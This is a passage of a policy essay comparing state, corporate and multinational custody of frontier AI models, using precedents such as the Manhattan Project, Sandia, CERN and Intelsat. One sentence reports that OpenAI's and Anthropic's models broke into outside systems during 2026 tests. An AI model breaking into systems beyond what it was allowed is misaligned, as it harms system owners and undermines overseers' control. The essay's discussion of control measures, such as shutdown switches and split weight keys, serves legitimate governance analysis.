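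The government might not need to buy the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, it can allocate scarce materials and make firms accept contracts that national defense requires. A president could perhaps use the act to claim so much compute for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that this might not work, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

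In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives three reasons not to race: America might lose, the contest might start a war, and humans might lose control of the AI. The paper adds that China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence, in which case an American crash program could provoke a race. Secrecy might not preserve a lead either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's view that key ideas would leak even from a project as secure as wartime Los Alamos, which Soviet spies penetrated.

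These are objections to racing, and a government could in theory run a single project slowly. If the project paused, no domestic competitor could overtake it, which is an advantage over the present arrangement. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to stay free to abandon a fast route to AGI if they find it unsafe. But a program that exists to beat China would be hard to stop. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany and continued after Germany surrendered.

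### Owning shares and holding weights

By late 2026 the argument had spread beyond national security specialists. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to a few rich men. He cites a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators would step in over models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman unfairly describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, since a threshold for blocking a model does not make lesser harms legal. His stronger objection is that a company with models to sell is helping to choose the threshold.

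Full nationalization would give the government the weights, but the people who know how to improve them could resign. A gap of about £60 a week between civil service and outside pay was one reason the government put contractors in charge of Aldermaston. The gap between government salaries and those of leading AI researchers is far larger, so a nationalized laboratory would probably need a status like AWE's today, as a publicly owned company that sets its own pay.

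Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the major AI companies, worth about $7 trillion. Under the plan, as described in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical account, an independent commission would hold the shares, use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public, and pay American families an annual dividend. OpenAI has suggested a stake of 5%, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly rejected the idea in private. President Trump, whose administration has taken stakes in as many as thirty companies, said he might take an AI stake.

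Cameron argues that the government cannot use its shares both to restrain the companies and to raise money, because technology firms pay small dividends and the government would have to sell shares, and so lose votes, to get cash. This is too strong, since an owner with half the votes could press for larger dividends. The slower growth that followed would suit Sanders, who wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But it would also make the companies worth less, so the plan is unlikely to deliver all the control and money it promises.

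Neither stake would make the government a custodian. The weights would stay on the same servers, and the companies' employees would still guard them. With half the votes, a commission could stop a product launch that came before the board, but it would not learn of a break-in or a dangerous test result unless somebody told it. A 5% holder could do little more than collect dividends. Aldermaston had the opposite arrangement for 28 years. The state owned the sites and decided on the use of the weapons, but held only a "golden share", a single share with special rights, in the company that ran the sites.

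### Too much power in one place

The main objection to state custody is that it could give a president or a ruling party the most capable AI in the country and leave nobody outside government able to match it. Under private ownership, a company can at least refuse the government's demands, as some found when they came under pressure in 2026. The scientists who fought the May–Johnson bill had a similar worry about the Army, so they pushed for a civilian commission.

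Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a modern equivalent. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what those models are allowed to do. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Dissenters could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and somebody would have to resolve them. A team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. The project would also have contingency plans in case insiders tried to seize power.

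Governments have tried some of these ideas, or something close to them:

| Safeguard | Nearest precedent | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Board with legal authority | The AEC | A majority of commissioners opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb; Truman ordered work on it in 1950 |
| Power to stop unsafe work | AWE's compliance office | It could halt any process, but it answered to the defence secretary |
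| Urgent warnings to leaders | CRITIC, a US intelligence alert system | It cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year |
| Compulsory reports on AI tests | President Biden's 2023 executive order | It never required particular tests, and Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Outside audit | Britain's National Audit Office | It exposed AWE's missing records but could not supply them |

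The technical parts of the plan have a better record than the restraints on leaders. CRITIC shows that a government can alert its leaders quickly, although someone still has to recognize the danger and raise the alarm. The president overruled the AEC, the closest precedent for Hastings-Woodhouse's board, on the biggest decision it faced. Biden's order lasted 15 months because his successor could revoke it with a signature. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish. A clear veto over training runs would also give it more power than the AEC had over weapons, but the officials who would have to enforce that veto against a president would work for the president.

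## The case for companies

The government owned the Manhattan Project, but it hired companies to build and run most of the factories. Physicists in Chicago were working out how to make plutonium in a reactor, but none of them had built an industrial plant. In 1942 General Groves asked DuPont, a maker of chemicals and explosives, to design, build and operate the whole plutonium works.

DuPont designed its own factories and machinery. During the First World War, it built an explosives plant near Nashville that could produce 900,000 pounds of powder a day, and a town for 30,000 people, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a Department of Energy history. But its executives did not want the plutonium job. Reactors were far outside the company's experience, and it was short of engineers. After a week studying the Chicago research, its experts thought regular production in 1945 was possible but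 unlikely. The executives accepted only after Groves told them that the president considered the work vital. Crawford Greenewalt, who later became the company's president, called it a "question of patriotic duty" in an interview quoted by the Nuclear Museum.

Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits from the First World War, so its leaders limited the company's fee to one dollar. They gave the government all the patents and said they would leave the atomic weapons business after the war. In return, the government covered DuPont's costs and any losses or liabilities, and let the company run the project its own way. The Chicago scientists had to take a subordinate role, and their relations with DuPont were tense at first.

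DuPont left Hanford in 1946, as it had promised, although the secretary of war pleaded with it to stay, and General Electric took over. In 1950 the AEC asked DuPont to build reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, for the hydrogen bomb program. Greenewalt asked for a letter from Truman confirming that national security required it, and Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company accepted the same terms as at Hanford. DuPont stayed at Savannah River until 1989.

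### AT&T at Sandia

Sandia began as the division of Los Alamos that assembled bombs, on a military base outside Albuquerque. When the AEC's commissioners inspected the weapons sites after the war, they found that the stockpile of ready bombs they had been counting on did not exist. They wanted a production center run by factory managers. The University of California (UC) was glad to give Sandia up, because its Regents thought a university should have nothing to do with ordnance in peacetime. UC kept Los Alamos, where its employees designed the bombs.

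*Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) describes how AT&T, the telephone monopoly, came to manage Sandia. Mervin Kelly, an executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, studied Sandia for the AEC and agreed that it needed industrial managers. The AEC then chose Kelly's parent company, AT&T, which had both a research laboratory and a manufacturer, Western Electric. In May 1949 Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, offering him a chance to perform "an exceptional service in the national interest". Officials signed the takeover agreement on 29 August, the day the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019).

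Wilson had reason to be wary. In January the Justice Department had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the combination that the AEC wanted to hire. He asked for assurances that the government would not use the Sandia contract against AT&T in court, and refused any profit. Some people suspected that he took the job to help AT&T's case. Furman, who wrote the history for Sandia while AT&T still ran it, doubts that this was the main motive and points out that the Justice Department refused even to postpone the suit. But the Defense Department sided with AT&T in later antitrust fights, and the company kept Western Electric under the 1956 settlement. AT&T may well have gained from the government's goodwill, though nobody can say how much of that goodwill came from Sandia.

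General James McCormack, who negotiated for the AEC, wanted AT&T to accept a fee so that the commission could "make AT&T pay for blunders". Western Electric's negotiator replied that a company working for nothing should be free to follow "good industrial practice", and he got his way. The government reimbursed almost every expense and accepted liability even for accidents caused by the contractor's negligence. The subsidiary that ran Sandia had hardly any assets beyond a $1,000 savings bond.

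AT&T lent Sandia managers and specialists from across its business and took them back when the laboratory no longer needed them. Sandia had 14 of them among 1,742 employees in 1949, about 70 in 1953, and 13 among 8,200 in 1987. Their influence was out of proportion to their numbers because Sandia's presidents came from Bell Laboratories and Western Electric. Until 1983 AT&T could sell Sandia only communications equipment, so it had little to gain from persuading Washington to buy more weapons.

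In 1992 AT&T announced that it would stop managing Sandia when its contract ended the next year. It gave few reasons, but the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab* described the company as having moved from its old public service ethic toward profit. The Department of Energy (DOE), criticized for pollution at plants such as Rocky Flats, was also pressing contractors to accept liability for accidents. AT&T earned nothing from Sandia, so it had no reason to take on such a large risk.

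### Operators who wanted to stay

Martin Marietta won the contract to run Sandia in 1993 and merged with Lockheed two years later. According to the National Research Council, the new operator's fee was about $25 million a year, or roughly 1% of what the government was spending on the laboratory by 2014. DOE extended the contract without competition in 1998, and in 2009 Sandia's managers began seeking another extension.

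The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014) describes how Sandia's managers tried to win a contract extension without competition. They hired three consultants, listed the officials and politicians who could influence the decision, and worked with Lockheed to persuade those people that competition would be bad for the country. They hoped for a seven-year extension, with a possible twelve more years after that, and paid for the campaign with the laboratory's federal funds.

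Sandia's managers replied that any long-term contractor would do the same and that the government needed the information to make a good decision. But in 2004 their own lawyer had warned that nobody could tolerate "even the suspicion" that Sandia was using contract money to help Lockheed compete. A 2010 email showed that they had used operating funds in the same way to win the extensions of 1998 and 2003. The Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015) reports that Sandia's operating company paid $4,790,042 in 2015 to settle the case without admitting liability. Chemistry World's *Lockheed Martin subsidiary allegedly misappropriated public funds to lobby Congress* reported that the money came out of Lockheed's $26 million fee. The company therefore lost almost a fifth of a year's earnings from Sandia.

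The scandal is good evidence that a paid operator will work to keep its contract, but weak evidence that profit harms the work itself. The National Research Council asked dozens of scientists at the three weapons laboratories for examples of fees distorting how managers ran the science, and received none. UC also held on to its contracts, avoiding competition for decades.

McCormack's question about how to punish a contractor came up again in 2014, in a dispute over how much of Lockheed's fee should depend on performance. An industry official quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol 18 No 20* asked how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could "bring the hammer down" on an operator that would receive its money anyway. Honeywell took over in 2017 under a contract that NNSA valued at $2.6 billion a year. Part of its fee is fixed, and the rest depends on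 its performance.

### When the technology is the business

DuPont could give up its nuclear work and go back to making nylon, and AT&T had its telephone business. Even Lockheed, which was mainly a weapons company, would have lost only a small part of its income if it had given up Sandia. An AI company would have almost nothing left to sell if it gave up its models.

Anthropic also has large financial obligations. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its stock market flotation disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic will owe that money whether or not its next model is safe to release. On Mowshowitz's reading, the filing also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals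 unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, and makes clear that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

So the record of DuPont and AT&T supports hiring companies for their skills, but it can't show that a company will restrain itself when restraint threatens its survival. Defenders of private AI need other arguments, and they have several.

### Why not nationalize?

The economist Tyler Cowen favors companies because he thinks they are better at building AI. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he argues that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful, and that America would lose its lead if the government took over. Even the Manhattan Project, which supporters of a similar project for AI can cite as a success of government control, depended on a company. Groves went to DuPont because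 neither the Army nor the physicists could build Hanford. The government now depends even more on outside skill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) observes that the government lacks the access, methods and talent to evaluate frontier models by itself, let alone build them.

Companies can also raise enormous sums without asking Congress. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 IPO and a private share sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Nicholas Zinner, 2026).

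In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI outright, and "soft" nationalization, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. Either way, he argues, officials end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, whereas competing firms try many ideas and drop the ones that fail. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

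This is a strong argument against giving the state a monopoly on AI products. It is a weaker argument for making companies the custodians, because a custodian sometimes has to hold a technology back, and competition gives firms little reason to do that. Thierer also treats a small government stake the same as government ownership of the laboratories, though a small stake would give the government far less say over research.

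The argument from power seems better. Anyone who builds a model has to decide which sources it should trust and which values it should reflect. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* warns that in a government model those choices would depend on who was in office. Private developers make the same choices, but a user who dislikes one company's model can switch to another's.

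DOE faced a similar question about warheads in 2005, when Lockheed, which already ran Sandia, bid with the University of Texas to run Los Alamos. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, said that winning would give one corporation "a monopoly over the design and engineering of complete nuclear warheads". The bid lost, and the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* mentioned Lockheed's role at Sandia as a possible drawback.

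Some AI companies have large financial stakes in their competitors. Google competes with Anthropic, but it bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when that company went public and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions. Microsoft, which develops its own models, held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Rivalry still limits what any one company can do with its models, but some companies profit when their rivals succeed.

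### A trust and a foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep investors from having final control. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the directors they have chosen now form a majority of the board. But Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the flotation gave a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes to a company owned by seven people, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to put profit first. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees, who have a great deal of money in the company, can together overrule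 the trust, which will gain control only when enough founders have left.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has firmer legal powers. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), it alone appoints the company's directors as long as it holds its special shares. Delaware's attorney general secured a promise that the directors will ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. A committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers the rule on directors the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states won.

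The rule covers only safety and security, so its effect depends heavily on who decides which questions fall into those categories. The OpenAI Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so it will have more money for its charitable work if the company prospers. AT&T avoided that conflict of interest at Sandia by refusing any fee or profit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance structures also did not prevent their models from breaking into outside systems during tests in 2026.

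### Who writes the rules?

Governments can restrain companies by law without nationalizing them, and three US states have started to do so. Their laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain what dangers the developers test for and what they will do about them. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

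| State | Law | Takes effect | Duties besides publishing a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | January 2026 | Report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York | RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois | SB 315 | January 2027 | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

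These laws do not guarantee that a framework is any good, which ARI, an American AI policy group, identifies as their main weakness in its plan *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A developer can also rewrite its own commitments. Khan finds the same conflict of interest in a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. A company would write its own framework, report on its own conduct and choose what to leave out as a trade secret, while the auditor would check only whether the company had followed the framework. Sandia's managers ignored their lawyer's warning for the sake of a contract worth $25 million a year to Lockheed, and AI companies judging their own models have thousands of times as much at stake.

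The best reply is to let the companies keep their models but take away their power to decide what counts as safe. Under ARI's plan, the government would set minimum standards, which it could raise but not lower. Federal examiners would test the models and inspect each company continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. In an emergency, senior officials could stop a company from training or using a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. OpenAI's proposal is much weaker. Its federal evaluator could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluator missed the deadline. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

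This would answer most of the objection if the examiners knew enough to challenge the companies. Britain's defence ministry had strong powers over Aldermaston but ended up borrowing experts from the contractor it supervised. The task is smaller for AI in one respect, because the United States has only about five frontier developers by Khan's count. But those developers employ most of the people who could examine them, and they pay far more than the civil service. ARI suggests hiring examiners through a national laboratory, which can pay more than a government department.

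## The case for a shared laboratory

A company, university or government with sole control of a frontier model can misuse it without anyone else's agreement. Supporters of a shared laboratory want several governments to pay for the most capable models, own them jointly and decide together how to use them. A president who wanted to use such a model against his opponents would then have to persuade or deceive other countries' governments as well as his own officials.

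Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares three ways of building advanced AI: through private companies, one government or an American-led group of allies. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments. He argues that AI could change people's lives so much that they ought to have a say in it, and that a group of elected governments represents more of them than one company or country does. He adds that rival states would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because it would be hard to plan one in secret with a dozen partners.

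A shared project could also reduce racing. If the members banned all other frontier training on their territory, their companies would no longer have to compete with one another, and the project might gain enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan from the research organization Forethought, counts the chance to take even short pauses as a major benefit. This benefit depends on the ban, because a shared laboratory that opened alongside the existing companies would be one more competitor.

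The argument from cost has held up less well. Belfield expected the data center for a leading model to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, which he thought only the very largest companies could consider. Anthropic alone has since committed to spending on that scale. American companies evidently don't need foreign governments to share the cost, but countries without a frontier company still can't compete unless they pool their money.

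A shared laboratory would also have drawbacks. Forethought warns that a shared project would be more bureaucratic than a national one, which could let rivals overtake it or lead to incompetent handling of a dangerous system. More partners would also mean more people who could leak information. A single international project would concentrate power more than several well-regulated companies would, even if nine governments shared it.

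### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

Many people who want a shared laboratory call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label, and concluded that it refers to completely different things. This summary of the catalogue comes from an online reply by the author of the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, who wrote the reply with the AI model Claude. Other sources bear out its four categories:

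- **A public research center.** In CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, part of a campaign that dates from 2018, a network of European researchers calls for AI facilities that the public would own and operate. Science|Business reported that CLAIRE and a robotics association asked for €100 billion over six years.
- **A safety institute.** Chatham House, a London think tank, noted after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that several countries had set up safety institutes but that no single global body researched or promoted safer AI.
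- **Shared European compute.** Bas and Acelas (2024), in *Compute for Good*, describe EuroHPC, a public-private consortium through which European countries already pool their supercomputers.
- **A joint builder of frontier models.** Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggests merging the leading AI efforts into one highly secure project. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, would start with a coalition of companies and countries that builds secure chips and data centers, and let it grow.

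Only a joint institution that builds frontier models would become their custodian. A shared supercomputer gives scientists somewhere to work, and a safety institute examines models that others hold. The comparison to CERN lets politicians avoid choosing among these options. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN", as the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* reports. Supporters of a research center, a supercomputer network or a frontier laboratory could each take her proposal to mean their own plan.

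### How CERN and Intelsat governed themselves

CERN's member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Under the convention that European governments signed in 1953, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* traces CERN's exclusion of the military to Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did much of the work of founding the laboratory. In 1946 Enrico Fermi, Amaldi's former mentor, offered him a professorship in Chicago. Amaldi was shocked by how secretive Fermi had become about research of military interest and turned the offer down. He wanted a European accelerator large enough to stop physicists leaving for America, and was convinced that real science had to happen without the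 military.

Seifert suspects that American officials supported the plan partly for military reasons, because a big laboratory without reactors would bind West Germany to its neighbors and might distract France from building a bomb. He calls his account a patchwork of inferences, so this motive is uncertain. About four and a half years passed between the first public proposal, in December 1949, and full ratification.

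A laboratory that guarded dangerous AI models could copy CERN's voting system, but it would have to give up much of CERN's openness, and governments would be unlikely to ignore the military uses of what it made. Belfield therefore considers CERN a poor analogy. Rival states can share a particle accelerator because it has little military value, but he thinks a joint American and Chinese frontier AI project is neither feasible nor desirable.

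Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer parallel to AI because it was a business with strategic aims. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Members voted in proportion to their use of the system, which they first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5% however many countries joined.

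That gave the Americans a veto, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of theirs. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On matters such as the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

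COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. Members earned a return on their investment and had free access to all the inventions and technical data. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The American majority did not last. The United States had promised to renegotiate the terms in order to get a quick agreement in 1964. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and made it easier for countries to set up separate systems. Regional satellites and fiber-optic cables later took much of the business, and the members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

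Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share a valuable technology it could have built alone. But a member with Intelsat's technical data still needed rockets and a great deal of money to compete. If an AI laboratory shared its model weights with members as freely, each of them would become a custodian of the technology.

### Plans led by Washington

Belfield models his plan on the program that developed the F-35 fighter, in which America's allies share the cost and get access in tiers that depend partly on how much they pay. He admits that the program is notorious for delays and overspending. Under his plan, the United States, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the leading companies would order the next generation of AI chips together and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a larger data center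 for each new generation. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, and the remaining private and national projects would join it.

The data centers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the buildings, networks and staff. People in member countries could use the models over the internet. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, with inspectors watching for unauthorized copies. Belfield compares this to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations. The comparison makes the plan look safer than it is, because a power station cannot copy its fuel as a licensee could copy the weights.

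The United States would consult its allies, who could object or leave but would have no vote. Belfield thinks voting would lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, which it would not accept. Threatening to leave would give allies the most influence at the beginning, when the project needs their money and chip factories. Once a powerful model was running in an American data center, an ally that left would lose access to it, but the United States would still have it.

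Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan is meant to prevent that. The founders would be the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China from joining later.

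The members would finance the project by buying shares, and would contract out the development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The shares would be divided as follows:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, meaning that they have stopped training frontier models | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

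A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing the values that developers train into it would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, or two-thirds of them. The founders' agreement looks like the firmer protection because companies could buy shares but not vote, so the United States might hold well over 52% of the votes cast.

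Forethought's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run, so the allies' check on a run would be physical. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. The founders would also encrypt the weights and each keep a part, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible", which matters because a data center has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. The scheme would therefore also need chips or guards that stopped the host country from copying the decrypted weights.

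Washington has little obvious reason to agree to this while its own companies lead. Forethought and Belfield both point to the supply chain. American companies depend on chips made in Asian factories with Dutch machines, and allies could withhold these or start a rival project. Belfield concedes that this is a weak threat, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also rely on the United States for their defense. Forethought thinks the bargaining would change if governments believed that AI was about to transform the balance of power. It describes its plan as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details, but the plan is unusually specific about which parties could block others.

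### Plans without Washington

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European laboratory. Its members would be EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would appoint one politician to the governing board. Votes would be weighted partly by how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the director and would have to approve any big increase in the scale of the models or any wide release. It would stay out of daily management, because countries that controlled the program budgets might favor their own industries.

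Two boards of independent experts would advise politicians. One would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and publish part of its findings, while the other would advise on scaling and deployment and check the safety rules. The division resembles the one between the US government and the University of California, but the European sponsor would be a committee of governments with its own outside experts.

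The laboratory would publish its models at first. When a model became too dangerous to publish, selected firms could license the weights, and when even that was too risky, the laboratory would keep the weights and sell access itself. Partner institutions across Europe could do the less sensitive research, while in-house teams did the rest at a secure central site. The budget would be €30–35 billion over the first three years, an estimate the think tank first made in *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues.

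*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader appeal to "bridge powers", countries with some AI talent and compute that cannot reach the frontier alone. Its lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Yoshua Bengio is a co-author. The paper puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It argues that countries that buy American or Chinese models risk having their data copied or their service cut off, while countries that refuse will fall behind. Bridge powers cannot count on free models either, because the leading states may ban the release of weights that have military uses.

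In a partnership, the members would govern the models together and each have guaranteed access. They would mostly use their own data centers on their own territory, so that no outside government could turn them off. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. Forethought, extending a different trend, puts the largest run at $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If Forethought is even roughly right, the bridge powers could not afford to keep up by conventional methods and would need the cheaper methods also hoped for in the blueprint.

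The blueprint's assumptions about talent are also optimistic. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that number includes emigrants who may have spent their whole careers in California, and a good salary and a worthy cause would not bring all of them home.

In April 2026, the AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, launched Project Tapestry, a looser arrangement than a shared laboratory. The project aims to build open frontier models at many sites instead of one. Each participant trains a shared base model on its own data and sends back only the updated weights, so it never has to share the data. According to the AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026), four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models together this way in September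 2026. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is the project's chief science adviser.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) argues that countries gain little independence from a model well behind the best. Training across separate sites may make it harder to catch up. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took around twice as long to train this way. Tapestry also protects data but not weights, which every site receives. That is reasonable for an open model, but it would be a bad choice for one that had to be guarded.

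### One laboratory for the world

The most radical plan, set out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would allow only one institution in the world to build advanced AI. Its member states would support it collectively, share the benefits equitably, and impose a global moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. Companies could still make narrow systems for particular tasks.

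*Taking control* (2023) describes a laboratory with closed facilities, a network with no outside connections, security clearances for staff, and regular attempts to find weaknesses in its defenses. Governments would enforce the moratorium by capping the compute that anyone else could use to train a model. With no competitors, researchers could take as long as they needed to learn to control a system before making it stronger. According to *We can prevent AI disaster*, they would share discoveries with the outside world only after showing that the discoveries were safe.

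MAGIC is the purest version of the argument against racing, but it depends completely on the moratorium, because a single country with enough chips would restart the race if it refused to join. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments could agree on a moratorium or how they would enforce it.

### A laboratory that only tests

A government can also share the work with an outside operator in its own country. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), on the same legal basis as Los Alamos. The Department of Commerce would sponsor it and choose an organization to run it. The laboratory would evaluate models, look for security flaws, help write international standards and advise on export controls. It might train small models for experiments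 but would not build frontier models.

The main reason to use an FFRDC is that it is exempt from many federal limits on pay. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum for most government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. An FFRDC can also let scientists publish, which many companies restrict. A trial version with a few dozen researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Some of the new laboratory's staff would need security clearances. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

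Federal rules require a sponsor to have enough expertise to judge its laboratory's work, but the department would be creating the laboratory because it was short of expertise. The federation suggests that a small team of specialists already at Commerce could oversee the laboratory. The choice of operator would matter too, because an AI company that ran the laboratory through a subsidiary would be testing its rivals' models.

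The plans differ most in who could use the models and who could stop a training run:

| Plan | Owner | Operator | Who may use the models | Who could stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | The US, allies and companies | Private contractors; US agencies handle security | Users in member countries | The US government |
| Intelsat for AGI | Shareholders, mainly governments | AI companies under contract | Members, and other countries in good standing | The US by its majority; founders through the shutdown switches |
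| European laboratory | Member states | A director and staff, with partner institutions | Anyone, licensed firms or customers, depending on the danger | The members' board, by refusing to approve a larger model |
| Project Tapestry | Each participant keeps its own data and models | Participants, at their own sites | Anyone, once the shared models are published | Each site, but only for its own part |
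| MAGIC | Member states | Its own researchers | Outsiders get only what is shown to be safe | Member states, for any run outside MAGIC |
| National AI Laboratory | US government | An outside organization under contract | Not applicable; it tests other developers' models | Nobody at the laboratory |

### An inspectorate instead?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the world needs inspectors more than another laboratory, because AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to the essay, a shared project would make the world much safer if it came with a pause and absorbed all the leading companies, but this is unrealistic because the heads of those companies have too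 much ego to merge. The politically realistic version, a European laboratory two or three generations behind the leaders, would not restrain anyone.

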